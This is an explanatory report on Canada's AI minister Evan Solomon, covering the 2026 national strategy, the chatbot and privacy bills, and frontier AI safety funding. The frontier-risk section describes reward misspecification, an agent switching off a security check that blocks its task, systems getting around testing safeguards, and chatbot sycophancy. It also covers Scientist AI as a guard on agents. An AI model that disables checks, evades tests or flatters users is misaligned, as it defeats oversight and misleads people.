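# Canada's AI Ministry under Evan Solomon

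## The office, its holder and the making of the 2026 strategy

The Minister of Artificial Intelligence and Digital Innovation is a member of Canada's federal cabinet. Prime Minister Mark Carney created the post on 13 May 2025, two weeks after a general election, and gave it to Evan Solomon, a former journalist who had just entered Parliament. Solomon leads on national AI strategy and on the law that governs how companies handle personal data. The government published its strategy, *AI for All*, on 4 June 2026. Throughout his time in office, there have been disputes over how to regulate AI companies, what to do about the risks of the most advanced models, and how to get more Canadians using AI while depending less on foreign suppliers.

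Before May 2025, AI was mostly the industry minister's responsibility, according to The Canadian Press's *Former journalist Evan Solomon named first-ever federal AI minister* (2025). Carney split that portfolio, making Mélanie Joly Minister of Industry and giving Solomon AI and digital innovation, according to BetaKit's *Mélanie Joly, Evan Solomon to run newly split Industry and Innovation portfolios*. Experts who spoke to The Canadian Press welcomed Solomon's appointment but could not tell how he would share responsibility for digital issues with his colleagues.

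Before entering politics, Solomon co-owned *Shift*, a magazine about digital culture, and hosted political programmes on the public broadcaster CBC and later on the private network CTV. He then became publisher of GZERO Media, which belongs to the political risk consultancy Eurasia Group, and joined the group's senior management. In April 2025 he won the seat of Toronto Centre for the Liberals. The Conservative MP Vincent Ho later asked whether his knowledge of Eurasia Group's clients created a conflict of interest. Solomon replied that he had resigned long before he ran, kept no financial interest in the firm and had never had to recuse himself, according to the House of Commons Standing Committee on Science and Research's *Evidence* (2025), the official transcript of its hearings.

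### A minister without a department

Despite Solomon's title, there is no department of artificial intelligence. His position relies on *An Act to amend the Salaries Act* (2018), which added eight ministerial positions and let the cabinet assign existing departments to support the people who hold them. On the day of Solomon's appointment, the cabinet assigned him two departments through the Canada Gazette's *Order Designating the Department of Industry and the Department of Canadian Heritage* (2025). The Department of Industry is the legal name of Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED), and Canadian Heritage is responsible for culture and broadcasting. Seven weeks later, on 3 July, the cabinet repealed that order and left him with Industry alone, through the Canada Gazette's *Order Designating the Department of Industry to Provide Support to the Minister* (2025). The Government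 of Canada's consolidated text of the July order was still current on 14 June 2026.

Section 5 of the Government of Canada's *Salaries Act* (2018) governs the support such a minister receives. Solomon may use ISED's services and facilities and delegate his own powers to its staff. The department's own minister holds certain financial powers, including those over payments, and may delegate them to Solomon. The section provides no budget for programmes. The two orders on support list no powers over AI, so his authority over it comes mainly from the prime minister's confidence and whatever his colleagues agree to leave to him.

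In practice, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED) does the AI ministry's work. Its officials wrote the notes for Solomon's December 2025 hearing, published as *Appearance before the Standing Committee on Science and Research* (2025). Mark Schaan, an associate deputy minister there, appears with him before committees. ISED also issues his press releases, most recently *Minister Solomon concludes visit to Germany to advance Canada's international AI partnerships* (2026), dated 3 November. Even the copyright in the national strategy formally belongs to the Crown as represented by the Minister of Innovation, Science and Industry.

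Some people wanted AI policy to move away from ISED, the department that promotes business. Matt Hatfield, executive director of the internet rights group OpenMedia, told The Wire Report in an interview carried by The Hill Times in 2025 that it was good to put "a bit more space" between AI and ISED. The July order left very little of that space, because although AI has a separate minister in cabinet, his advice still comes from ISED.

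Solomon is also the minister responsible for the Federal Economic Development Agency for Southern Ontario, which lends and grants money to businesses in the country's most populous region. His formal authority over the agency is clearer than his authority over AI, because the cabinet gave him all of the industry minister's powers, duties and functions over it in the Canada Gazette's *Order Transferring from the Minister of Industry to the Minister* (2025). According to Solomon's account in openparliament.ca's *Evidence of meeting #22 for Science and Research*, the agency has put more than $420 million (Canadian dollars, here and below) over the past decade into projects with some element of AI adoption, much of it as interest-free loans.

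### Who decides what

On 14 April 2026, Solomon described to senators how three ministers divide the work of protecting children online (Senate of Canada, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). He is in charge of updating the 26-year-old private-sector privacy law. Marc Miller, the Minister of Canadian Identity and Culture, is "more or less" responsible for online harms. Sean Fraser, the justice minister, is responsible for the criminal law on sexual deepfakes, which are fabricated intimate images of real people. Fraser's bill was already before Parliament when Solomon spoke. Miller introduced Bill C-34, on social media and chatbots, on 10 June 2026, and Solomon introduced the privacy bill, C-36, five days later.

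Miller is also responsible for copyright. When an MP asked in June 2026 how the government would protect artists whose work is used to train AI models, Solomon said Miller was dealing with it (House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology, *Evidence*, 2026). Joly remains responsible for broader industrial policy and for the department that she and Solomon both use.

The Treasury Board, the cabinet committee that manages the public service, is responsible for the government's own use of AI. It sets the rules on automated decisions and staff use of generative AI, and its secretariat keeps a public register of AI uses, which listed about 413 by June 2026. Solomon promotes AI in government and signed an agreement with the Toronto company Cohere to explore its use there, but he does not write the rules.

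A hearing on 5 February 2026 showed the limits of Solomon's responsibilities. According to the House of Commons Standing Committee on Access to Information, Privacy and Ethics (the ethics committee) in its *Evidence* (2026), Conservative Michael Barrett asked whether it was acceptable that a tax agency chatbot named Charlie had, by his figures, cost $18 million and given wrong information 66% of the time. Solomon said Canadians expect the highest standards and referred to the rules of the Treasury Board and the procurement department, but he never called the result unacceptable. That may have been ordinary ministerial caution, but he was also not responsible for fixing the chatbot.

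### The law that lapsed

Solomon took office with no general AI law to administer. The previous Liberal government had proposed one in June 2022, the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA), as the third part of a privacy bill, C-27. AIDA targeted "high-impact" systems but left the definition of that term to later regulations. In 2023 the government proposed a list of classes of such systems, which included hiring, biometric identification and policing.

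A company responsible for a high-impact system would have had to work out how it might injure people or produce biased results, take steps to reduce those risks, and check that the steps worked. It would also have had to keep records and publish a plain-language description of the system. If the system caused serious harm, or was likely to, the company would have had to tell the minister, who could have ordered an audit or, where harm was imminent, told the company to stop using the system. Companies that broke these rules could have faced large fines tied to their worldwide revenue. The industry minister would have enforced the rules, helped by a commissioner from the same department, ISED. This is one reason groups such as OpenMedia cared about how separate responsibility for AI was from ISED.

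The bill was still in a House of Commons committee when the Governor General prorogued Parliament in January 2025, on the advice of Prime Minister Justin Trudeau. Prorogation ends a session along with any bills that have not passed, so AIDA died without being defeated in a vote. An election followed, and Carney's government chose not to bring the bill back in its old form.

### Thirty days of consultation

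The government began work on a new strategy in the autumn of 2025 with what it called a sprint. For 30 days the public could submit views through an online portal, while a 28-member task force picked by the government wrote reports on subjects such as safety, skills, infrastructure and adoption. Solomon told the science committee that the members came from research, industry, labour and civil society. The portal drew more than 11,300 submissions in what he described as the largest digital consultation in the department's history.

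Opposition began with the process. About 160 academics, lawyers, civil society organisations and human rights groups signed an open letter, which the Bloc Québécois MP Luc Thériault read into the record of the ethics committee. The signatories objected to the "contrived urgency" of the timetable for such a complex subject. They said the survey used leading language, fixed the framing in advance and put business interests first. They also said the task force lacked adequate representation from human rights and civil liberties groups.

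Jonathan Roberge, a professor at Quebec's Institut national de la recherche scientifique, criticized ISED's use of AI to go through the submissions. He compared it to "a dog chewing its own tail", since the tool might bring its own biases to a report about AI. Thériault also pointed out that the portal had accepted anonymous replies, which made it unclear how the department could know that real people had written them.

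Solomon's defence was mostly about speed. He said staff working unaided would have needed eight to ten months to do what the tool did in eight days. He also said that its summaries "were not determinative", that government staff had been involved throughout, and that he and his team had read all 28 task force reports themselves. He cited later meetings with provinces, Black technology workers and the National Chief of the Assembly of First Nations as evidence that nothing was settled in advance. When asked how many of the 160 signatories he had met, he said he did not know who they were.

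That reply answers only some of the criticism. The later meetings weaken the complaint about the 30 days, because the government kept listening for the seven more months it took to publish the strategy. But Solomon did not defend the survey's wording, and later round tables cannot undo the effect of a question that steered respondents. On membership, the two sides were partly addressing different points, since a task force can include civil society and still have no one who works on civil liberties. The complaint about anonymity may be the weakest. Submissions to a consultation are not votes, so a flood of fake ones does damage only if officials count them as votes, though that could perhaps happen unnoticed in an automated summary of 11,300 texts.

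Rights advocates felt left out, and Conservatives also questioned who had a say in the strategy. Tony Baldinelli asked why the task force had no seat for electricity and nuclear groups when data centres need so much power. In June 2026, Kelly DeRidder pointed out that Google, Amazon, IBM and Tesla had all sent submissions, and asked how Solomon had made sure that the voices behind the strategy were Canadian. Solomon answered that the government "took consultation, not dictation" and that foreign firms employ Canadians.

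Publication of the results also caused a dispute. On 3 December 2025 Solomon told the science committee that all the public submissions "will be made public", but moments later he spoke of summaries. On 2 February 2026 ISED posted the 28 reports and a summary of the public submissions. The same day the Bloc MP Maxime Blanchette-Joncas, who had asked in December for the names of everyone who took part, moved to order the full submissions produced. His motion was directed in part to a "Department of Artificial Intelligence and Digital Innovation", but no department has that name.

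### From three pillars to six

The strategy was late by Solomon's own dates. In December he promised it for the new year, and at a 2 February hearing, transcribed on openparliament.ca, he promised it "this quarter", which meant by the end of March. In mid-April he was still telling the Senate it was upcoming. Carney announced it on 4 June, about nine weeks after the quarter had ended. The privacy bill also slipped, from the first quarter to 15 June. Solomon had called an early-2026 release of the strategy almost two years ahead of schedule, so the June release was still ahead of the original timetable.

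The plan changed shape along the way. In February it had three parts, in the order build, empower, protect. By April the order was protect, empower, build. The final text, the Government of Canada's *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026), has six pillars:

1. Protecting Canadians and safeguarding democracy, through privacy and online safety laws and work on AI safety.
2. Empowering Canadians, through training, access to AI tools, and support for Canadian languages and culture.
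3. Powering shared prosperity, by spreading AI among smaller businesses and in public services.
4. Building a sovereign foundation of computing capacity, research and talent.
5. Scaling Canadian AI companies, with growth capital and with the government as a customer.
6. Building partnerships and alliances with trusted countries.

The first and last pillars come under trust, the second and third under opportunity, and the other two under sovereignty. The Government of Canada's 5 June press release, *Minister Solomon highlights Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026), summarizes the reasoning: people will not adopt AI unless they trust it, and adoption will not benefit Canada unless Canadians have the skills to use it and some control over the infrastructure. Several pillars lie largely outside Solomon's authority. Miller is responsible for online safety and the Treasury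 Board for the rules on AI in public services, while schools and electricity are provincial responsibilities.

### Questions in Parliament

MPs have complained about access to the minister almost as often as about his policies. By its chair's count, the ethics committee had asked Solomon to appear 11 times before he came in February 2026. The committee's motion called for two hours, but he stayed for one. Three days earlier, he had also stayed for one hour at the science committee, where MPs had voted unanimously for two. Baldinelli asked why a minister so fond of the word "sprint" was "racing out the door". Solomon answered that he was delighted to be there. When the ethics committee asked him to stay longer, he said that he was scheduled for an hour and had other events. By then he had appeared before the science committee twice in ten weeks, and in April he answered questions from the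 whole Senate, so his dealings with the ethics committee support the charge that he avoids Parliament better than his overall record does.

Solomon has mostly answered questions about his powers by naming another minister. Barrett offered Conservative support for the deepfake provisions of the justice minister's Bill C-16 if the government would split them from its sentencing provisions, but Solomon could only promise to pass the message on. Gabriel Hardy, also a Conservative, asked who would supply power for new data centres, and Solomon replied that provincial regulators allocate electricity. In June, Raquel Dancho told him at the industry committee that the country's first AI minister should have made cybersecurity a main pillar of his strategy. He referred her to the separate defence industrial strategy and to the government's cybersecurity agencies.

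Each of these answers was correct, but a federal cabinet has to divide its work, so no single minister answers to Parliament for AI as a whole. DeRidder came close to raising this when she asked for an operational plan with timelines that would also cover procurement, defence and infrastructure. Solomon replied with the strategy's targets and the funding for them. He gave no date for such a plan and did not explain how he would make other departments do their share.

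At the same hearing, Gabriel Ste-Marie of the Bloc asked whether the strategy would come with an artificial intelligence bill similar to AIDA, the old part 3 of Bill C-27. He found plenty in the document on developing the industry but nothing on oversight. Solomon spoke about job targets, the literacy programme and the number of action items, and when Ste-Marie pressed him, he talked about the two bills his government had just introduced. He did not say whether a successor to AIDA would follow.

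## Rules for AI companies: one general law or several specific ones

Solomon had given his view of general AI rules a year before Ste-Marie asked about them. In his first speech as minister, on 10 June 2025, he said Canada would move away from "over-indexing on warnings and regulation" and make sure its economy benefited from AI, The Canadian Press reported. His regulatory priority would be privacy and data protection. He compared AI to a bucking bronco that would be hard to saddle, but said government could at least stop it from kicking people. He also said the United States and China did not want to accept constraints, so Canada would have to build its rules in steps.

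Many in business had wanted something like this. The law firm Gowling WLG later wrote that stakeholders had encouraged the government to separate privacy reform from AI regulation. Rights advocates were less happy, and published an open letter against the AI sprint that autumn.

### The arguments on each side

Solomon's case for several specific laws is strongest where a regulator already knows the field. He gives the example of medical devices. Health Canada decides whether a device that uses AI can be sold, and its reviewers know more about reading scans than a general AI regulator would. A chatbot that a teenager treats as a friend and a model that sets credit limits do different kinds of harm, so a single law for both has to be vague or very long. AIDA was vague, and privacy reform lapsed along with it because the two shared a bill. *AI for All* made the minister's preference government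 policy by choosing targeted laws over a standalone AI law, according to DLA Piper's *Canada tables Bill C-36*.

He also argues that heavy rules could drive companies away. This claim is harder to test, because nobody can count the firms that a lapsed bill would have put off. The government does not seem to think every strict rule has this effect, since it now proposes to fine foreign companies a share of their worldwide revenue.

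Supporters of a general law answer that existing regulators can act only within their own statutes. For example, no federal agency approves programs that rank job applicants. The Canadian Labour Congress, the country's largest union federation, wanted stronger protection for workers when MPs studied AIDA. A general law would also put duties on companies before anyone is hurt, whereas complaints to regulators usually come afterwards.

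Child-safety groups have asked for binding duties, though not necessarily for one law covering all AI. Lianna McDonald of the Canadian Centre for Child Protection called the introduction of Bill C-34 a "historic day" in a statement the Government of Canada (2026) published with the bill. The government has moved somewhat closer to these groups' position since Solomon's first speech. Officials wrote in the Government of Canada's *Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act* that voluntary action by digital services had not kept pace with online harms.

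Companies' main worry about the new duties is uncertainty. DLA Piper's *An overview of Canada’s Safe Social Media Act (Bill C-34)* (2026) warns clients that later regulations will decide most of the bill's scope. It adds that penalties based on revenue could threaten the survival of a company with high sales and thin margins, and that the safety plans companies must publish could help class-action lawyers build cases against them. These complaints are reasonable, but a general law would probably make the uncertainty worse. AIDA, a general bill, also left its central definition to regulations.

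### Tumbler Ridge and Grok

Two events in early 2026 tested Solomon's preference for light regulation. On 10 February an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia, most of them at a school. OpenAI had banned the shooter's ChatGPT account in June 2025, after its systems for detecting misuse flagged conversations about gun violence. The Wall Street Journal reported that about a dozen employees had discussed the account and that some wanted to alert the police. The company decided not to because its threshold for a referral was a credible and imminent plan to hurt someone, and it did not see one. It contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) only after the shooting.

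Solomon summoned OpenAI's safety staff to Ottawa. After meeting them on 24 February, he said he was disappointed that they had brought no substantial new safety measures. Two days later the company sent him a list of changes. It had loosened its criteria for referring users to police, which no longer required a user to discuss a target, a means and a time. It would also set up a direct contact with Canadian police and get better at catching banned users who opened new accounts, as the shooter had done. OpenAI said that under the new criteria it would have reported the account it banned in June 2025.

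Political pressure changed OpenAI's policy in about two weeks, much faster than any bill could have. But that pressure came only after eight deaths and a newspaper report, and OpenAI can change the criteria again.

The other case involved Grok, the chatbot built into Elon Musk's social network X. Around the New Year, users used it to produce sexualized images of real women and, in some cases, children. Solomon called deepfake sexual abuse a form of violence and said platforms and AI developers had a duty to prevent it. He also said Canada was not considering a ban on X. Privacy Commissioner Philippe Dufresne investigated and found that X had broken Canadian privacy law. X was still breaking the law in mid-June, according to a headline that ran with BetaKit's *With update to Canada’s privacy laws, feds are building a “super-regulator”*.

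Dufresne could not fine the company. He can only take his findings to the Federal Court, which is slow and expensive (Osman, 2026, *Canadians could demand firms delete their personal data under new privacy bill*). He had the same problem in 2025 with the genetic testing company 23andMe, which his British counterpart fined $4.2 million. The Grok case therefore weakens the argument that existing regulators are enough, because Canada's regulator was willing to enforce a law that applied but had no power to penalize the company.

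### What Bill C-34 would require of chatbots

The House of Commons of Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026) is mostly about social media, but it also sets separate duties for AI chatbots. These duties apply to publicly accessible systems that hold human-like conversations and can simulate a lasting relationship, such as friendship or therapy. A service is covered if it has enough users, and cabinet will set that number later. Cabinet can also add a smaller service that poses a significant risk.

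The company running such a chatbot would have a "duty to act responsibly", which has several parts:

- It must take adequate steps to reduce the risk that the chatbot gives users harmful content. The bill lists seven kinds, including incitement to violence, content that leads children to harm themselves, and sexual deepfakes.
- If a user expresses suicidal thoughts or an intention to seriously hurt anyone, the chatbot must immediately break off and direct the user to a crisis service where a human being is available.
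- It must reduce the risk that the chatbot poses as a human or a licensed professional, manipulates users into an emotional attachment that could cut them off from other people, or encourages suicide or violence.
- It must give users a way to flag failures and a person to contact about them.

These duties would apply to a chatbot that makes sexual deepfakes, as Grok did. The bill's definition includes AI-generated images that show an identifiable person nude or nearly nude without their consent, if viewers would probably take the images for real. A regulated social network would normally have 24 hours to block such an image after finding it or after a user flags it.

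However, the blogger arcanistzed points out in *The Safe Social Media Act Has a Chatbot Problem* that the definition of a chatbot may miss AI toys, because it covers only systems available on a website or through an application. Ridder (2026) reports in *AI safety advocates say bill a good 'first step' on regulation* that two AI safety advocates called the chatbot rules a good first step. One of them, the computer scientist Kevin Leyton-Brown, said Ottawa would need to go further on sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to flatter users and agree with them.

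As introduced, C-34 would not have required OpenAI to call the police, even if the bill had been in force in June 2025 and ChatGPT had been a regulated service. The crisis duty applies when a user "expresses" an intention to cause death or serious injury, and describing scenes of gun violence might not count. Even if it did, the chatbot would only have had to stop and refer the user to a crisis service.

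Section 17 would require the Digital Safety Commission to write guidelines on when a company "should notify" the RCMP that someone may kill or seriously injure another person. But none of the chatbot duties requires a company to follow those guidelines. A company would have to include its criteria for contacting police, if it has any, in the safety plan it files with the Commission, according to Epoch Times' *Bill C-34’s AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk*. Under these rules, OpenAI could have filed its old threshold and still made the same decision not to contact police.

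Section 52 of the bill requires companies to take any measures that regulations set for users who express an intention to kill or injure, so a regulation might be able to make reporting compulsory. It is hard to say whether it should. The Epoch Times article objects that even the current wording exposes private conversations to police review, and a firm duty to report would lead companies to report many people who were only venting or writing fiction. The government settled for making companies disclose their thresholds. Disclosure would have let outsiders criticize OpenAI's threshold before the shooting, but would not have changed the threshold.

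### What Bill C-36 would change

Solomon's Bill C-36 would replace Canada's private-sector privacy law and apply to banks, shops and insurers as well as AI developers. It would recognize privacy as a fundamental right, treat children's information as sensitive, and require companies to explain in plain language what they do with people's data.

People could ask a company to delete their information, which Solomon presents as a tool against deepfakes. Osman reports exceptions for fraud prevention, possible lawsuits and cases where deletion would hurt the company more than keeping the data would hurt the person. Vass Bednar of the Canadian Shield Institute, a policy think tank, told BetaKit that deletion may be nearly impossible once a company has trained a model on the data.

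When a company uses an automated system to make a decision with legal or similarly significant effects, such as whether to approve a mortgage, it would have to explain the decision to the person affected. It would also have to describe its use of such systems in its public privacy policy. According to Gowling WLG, people must also have a way to challenge the result.

The bill is less definite about surveillance pricing than the government's publicity suggests. In surveillance pricing, a company uses what it knows about a customer to charge that person more. The Government of Canada (2026) listed preventing this among the bill's requirements, but Solomon acknowledged that the bill does not mention it by name. He will instead ask the new regulator to write guidance because, according to paNOW's *Ottawa’s new surveillance pricing rules not likely to take effect before 2028* (2026), he thinks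 a simple ban could also prohibit loyalty discounts. Bednar doubts that the distinction between a discount and a higher personal price will work with real business models.

Solomon says a company that ignores this guidance will be breaking the law. That is plausible, because the guidance would interpret a binding rule in C-36 about appropriate uses of data. The RCMP guidelines in C-34 do not interpret any such rule.

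### Are the fines really in the billions?

In September 2026 Solomon promised a regulator that could hold big technology companies to account "with billions of dollars in fines", according to BetaKit's *AI minister affirms Canada will have tech super-regulator “with teeth”* (2026). Both bills set the maximum as a fixed sum or a percentage of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. For a company with revenue of $50 billion, the percentage always decides:

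| Penalty | Maximum under the bill | Company with $50 billion in revenue |
|---|---|---|
| C-34, administrative penalty | $10 million or 3% | $1.5 billion |
| C-34, fine on summary conviction | $15 million or 4% | $2 billion |
| C-34, fine on indictment | $20 million or 5% | $2.5 billion |
| C-36, administrative penalty | $10 million or 3% | $1.5 billion |
| C-36, fine on indictment | $25 million or 5% | $2.5 billion |

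The Commission could impose the administrative penalties itself, but the fines would require a criminal conviction. Summary conviction is the simpler procedure for less serious cases. Under C-34, a company could be fined for acts such as defying a Commission order, obstructing an inspector or giving false information, according to Fasken's *Government of Canada introduces the Safe Social Media Act* (2026). A chatbot company that only failed to take adequate safety measures would therefore face the 3% penalty first. Under C-36, the higher fine is for knowingly breaking certain provisions.

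Solomon's claim correctly describes the maximum for very large companies. A 3% penalty reaches $1 billion only when revenue passes about $33 billion, and a company with revenue of $1 billion would face at most $30 million. C-34 counts the revenue of the whole corporate group, so the maximum would also be high for a small chatbot subsidiary of a very large company. It also treats each day of a continuing violation as a separate violation, which could in theory multiply the total. Under C-36, by contrast, the 3% cap covers everything found in a single investigation, according to Insurance Business' *New federal privacy bill imposes penalties and data duties on insurers*.

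Actual penalties would probably be much lower. Under C-34, the Commission must consider a company's ability to pay, and must use penalties to encourage compliance, not to punish. A company that took reasonable care would also have a defence.

### One regulator for safety and privacy

The sharpest dispute about C-36 is over who would enforce it. The bill would move oversight of private-sector privacy from the Privacy Commissioner to the Digital Safety Commission, leaving the Commissioner to oversee only the government's own handling of data. Michael Geist, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, considers this the bill's most consequential change. He writes in *Canada's Digital Super-Regulator* that the Commission already had an enormous job under C-34, including age checks, design standards for children and several kinds of harmful content. Under C-36, its five members would also oversee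 how every bank, airline and shop handles personal data.

Geist's other objection is about independence. The Privacy Commissioner is an agent of Parliament, confirmed by both houses and reporting directly to them. The commissioner's replacement would be a member of the Commission chosen by cabinet. Geist found no peer democracy that has the body that polices online harms also regulate private-sector privacy. OpenMedia's *Fix Bill C-36* adds that the new body would report to Solomon, whose job includes attracting AI investment.

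The government replies that the Commission will operate at arm's length and that one body will regulate more consistently, especially on questions such as age checks, which involve both safety and privacy. The consistency argument has some merit, because a social network could otherwise face one regulator demanding better proof of age and another telling it to collect less data.

But Britain and Australia have the same overlap, and Geist notes that their separate regulators deal with it through joint statements and a formal agreement. The argument also has little to do with how an insurer uses medical records. The power to fine doesn't depend on the move either, since Dufresne has asked for it for his own office. The merger would also remove a check. C-34 makes the Commission consult the Privacy Commissioner on age verification, and Geist says the government plans to repeal that requirement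 once C-36 takes effect.

Officials expect setting up the new regulator to take up to 18 months after C-36 becomes law. Dufresne would keep his present role and powers during the transition, so a case like Grok could end the same way. The delay also affects C-34, whose social media age limit could begin before the Commission can grant exemptions. *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?* (Geist, 2026) describes how Conservative MPs attacked this in the October debate. The Commission must also exist before it can write the chatbot guidelines on contacting police. If C-34 passes in early 2027 and the estimate holds, the guidelines might not appear until well into 2028.

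### What neither bill covers

Both bills leave out the core of AIDA, its duties on the makers and operators of high-impact systems. The law firm WeirFoulds notes that C-36 has no equivalent. C-34 has some similar duties, but only for the services it regulates.

Under AIDA, for example, the operator of a hiring program would have had to look for biased results and reduce them. Under C-36, a rejected applicant could ask for an explanation but probably couldn't tell that the program rejected women more often than men. An AI system that uses no personal data and doesn't converse with people, such as one that controls machinery, would fall outside both bills. Neither bill would make developers test their most capable models before release.

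The Bloc Québécois has pressed Solomon on this gap without getting a commitment either way. The Conservatives have focused on other problems. They want C-34 to use the stricter criminal-law definition of hate speech, and they object that millions of adults may have to prove their age.

C-34 is further along than C-36. The House of Commons heritage committee began hearings on C-34 in November 2026, and OpenMedia asked there for a more independent Commission, according to Schuler, in *OpenMedia to CHPC*. On 5 December, one day of public testimony remained and amendments were to follow in the new year, according to MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026). Miller says he is open to changes, but the Liberals have a majority and can vote down any they dislike. In late July, C-36 was at second reading and had not yet been debated, according to the Parliament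 of Canada's *C-36* (2026).

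## Risks from the most advanced AI: testing, research and an international board

Bills C-34 and C-36 would not require developers to test their most capable models before releasing them. In Vancouver on 10 November 2026, a reporter asked Solomon whether Canada should slow its adoption of AI and whether it had enough safeguards. He answered that Canada already regulates much of the AI in use, and repeated his example of medical devices. According to *Minister shares concerns about ‘frontier of AI’* (Jäger, 2026), he was less confident about frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. He called the alignment problem a real concern, describing it as "we think it's going to do one thing and it goes rogue".

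The problem comes from how developers train these systems. They reward a model for results rather than specifying its goals, and it may learn to earn the reward in a way nobody intended. A model that only answers questions can do limited damage this way, but one that operates computers by itself might switch off a security check that is blocking its task. In September 2026, Carney and other leaders signed a call for tighter control of frontier AI. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) opens with a warning that capable systems had recently got around testing safeguards.

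Solomon told the Vancouver press conference that "there's a domestic response and there's an international response". He listed his privacy bill, the new digital regulator and more money for the Canadian AI Safety Institute (CAISI) as domestic measures, and pointed to a proposed Technology Stability Board as an international one. He also mentioned research with the United Kingdom and the work of the Montreal computer scientist Yoshua Bengio.

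Of the domestic measures he named, only CAISI works directly on alignment, which is whether a model follows its developers' intentions. Much of the list deals with other problems. For example, a right to have a deepfake deleted helps the person depicted but doesn't affect alignment.

### What the Canadian AI Safety Institute can do

Justin Trudeau's government promised the institute $50 million in April 2024 and launched it that November. The money came from a $2.4 billion AI package that also set aside $5.1 million for the office of an AI and Data Commissioner, according to Evertiq's *Canada commits CAD 2.4bn to grow its AI sector*. The commissioner would have helped enforce AIDA, so when that bill lapsed, the institute continued without the enforcement office planned to work alongside it.

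CAISI is part of ISED, but other organizations do much of its research. The Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), a research charity in Toronto, funds projects that academics propose. The National Research Council, the government's laboratory agency, works on questions that the government chooses. CAISI also takes part in an international network of similar institutes, which in July 2025 published the results of a joint exercise on testing AI agents, systems that act through a series of steps with little supervision. The participants mainly wanted to learn how to test agents rather than to rank particular models.

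*AI for All* adds $50 million for CAISI to track new risks, do technical research and carry out "transparent evaluations" of models. The government also plans a certification programme to help people recognize trustworthy AI products. It had political reasons to act, since the strategy cites a finding that half of Canadians regard AI as a threat to humanity.

CAISI can ask a company for access to a model but cannot require it. Parliament has not passed a law giving the institute powers of its own, and the strategy promises only that Canada will "proactively work with" frontier companies. Voluntary access can still be useful. In late 2024, the British and American institutes tested one Anthropic model and one OpenAI model before release, though no law required it. But when access is voluntary, the company decides which version the testers see and for how long, and it can release the model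 whatever they find.

In November 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and the Canadian company Cohere promised to support evaluation by qualified outsiders "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". The promise gives CAISI a better basis for requesting access to their models, but it does not guarantee access to any particular one, and the companies may well disagree with the institute about what is appropriate.

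### Borrowing British expertise

Canada's closest partner in this work is the UK AI Security Institute. The two countries' governments first agreed to cooperate in May 2024. On 30 July 2025, the Government of Canada (2025) announced that it would invest with Britain in alignment research. BetaKit's *Canada’s AI safety institute pledges $1 million to UK counterpart* reports that Canada contributed $1 million to the British institute's Alignment Project, a research fund of about $29 million. This was about 3% of the total, so its main effect was to give Canada a place in the project. CAISI paid the money through CIFAR, and Bengio joined the project's advisory board.

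The two governments renewed their partnership on 13 October 2026, while Solomon was visiting London. They agreed to work on compatible security standards and hold regular exchanges on new capabilities, risks and testing methods, according to the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026). They will also share sensitive reports through the Five Eyes, their intelligence alliance with the United States, Australia and New Zealand.

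Sharing reports may help Canada most, because it could learn about dangerous capabilities in models it has not tested. Staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations are less certain, because the governments agreed only to explore them. Canada would still depend on access that companies have chosen to give the British.

### Bengio, Hinton and an AI without goals

Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, working in Canada, did much of the research behind modern AI, and both now warn that it could become uncontrollable. In October 2025 they signed an international statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human abilities, until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. Canada has not adopted such a ban. Solomon has responded to Bengio mainly by funding his research and supporting international oversight.

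Bengio founded the non-profit LawZero in June 2025 to build what he calls Scientist AI. Most leading companies are building agents, which pursue goals by taking actions. Bengio thinks the danger comes from combining great intelligence with goals, so he wants a system with only the intelligence. Scientist AI would have neither memory nor goals, according to The Logic's *Ottawa will back LawZero as Bengio’s research lab seeks money to expand*. It would try to explain the world and estimate how likely statements are to be true.

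Such a system could also act as a safeguard on an AI agent. Before the agent acted, Scientist AI would estimate the chance that the action would cause harm, and the software around the agent would block the action if that chance was too high. The design is attractive because an AI that has no goals has no reason to give a deliberately false estimate.

Bengio still has to show that training Scientist AI will not give it hidden goals. When used as a guard, it must also predict the results of plans made by an agent that may be more capable than it is, and a poor prediction could let a harmful action through. Even if the guard works perfectly, a careless developer could decide not to use it. Scientist AI therefore couldn't replace a safety law, though it could make one easier to obey.

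LawZero (2026) announced on 16 September that Canada and Germany would jointly provide it with up to $300 million. Jäger writes that the two countries have invested $150 million, a widely repeated figure that may be one country's share if they divided the cost equally. The $300 million is a maximum, so LawZero may receive less.

The commitment grew over several months. In February 2026, Canadian and German ministers named LawZero as a possible area of cooperation, according to the Government of Canada's *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance* (2026). LawZero could not yet say how much it wanted from Ottawa. It had reportedly raised an initial US$30 million from donors, and the Gates Foundation later gave it a major grant. LawZero will use the new money to hire researchers, open a Berlin office and obtain computing power in Canada from Hypertec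 and 5C, according to BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* (2026).

If Canada is paying half, its share could exceed the $100 million it has promised CAISI since 2024. Canada would then be committing more money to inventing a safer kind of AI than to checking the kinds that companies already sell. The research may be worth that much, but it will not show whether next year's models are safe. Government funding is also somewhat at odds with LawZero's non-profit structure, which was chosen partly to protect it from government pressure.

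### From adoption to a Technology Stability Board

Safety was secondary in Canada's early AI diplomacy under Carney. When he hosted the G7 at Kananaskis, Alberta, in June 2025, the leaders' statement on AI concentrated on prosperity. The leaders promised a roadmap to help smaller businesses adopt AI and a competition to find ways of using it in government.

Other governments were also giving AI safety less prominence. Britain hosted the first in a series of global summits in 2023 and called it the AI Safety Summit. India hosted the fourth in New Delhi in February 2026 as the AI Impact Summit, with safe and trusted AI as one of seven themes.

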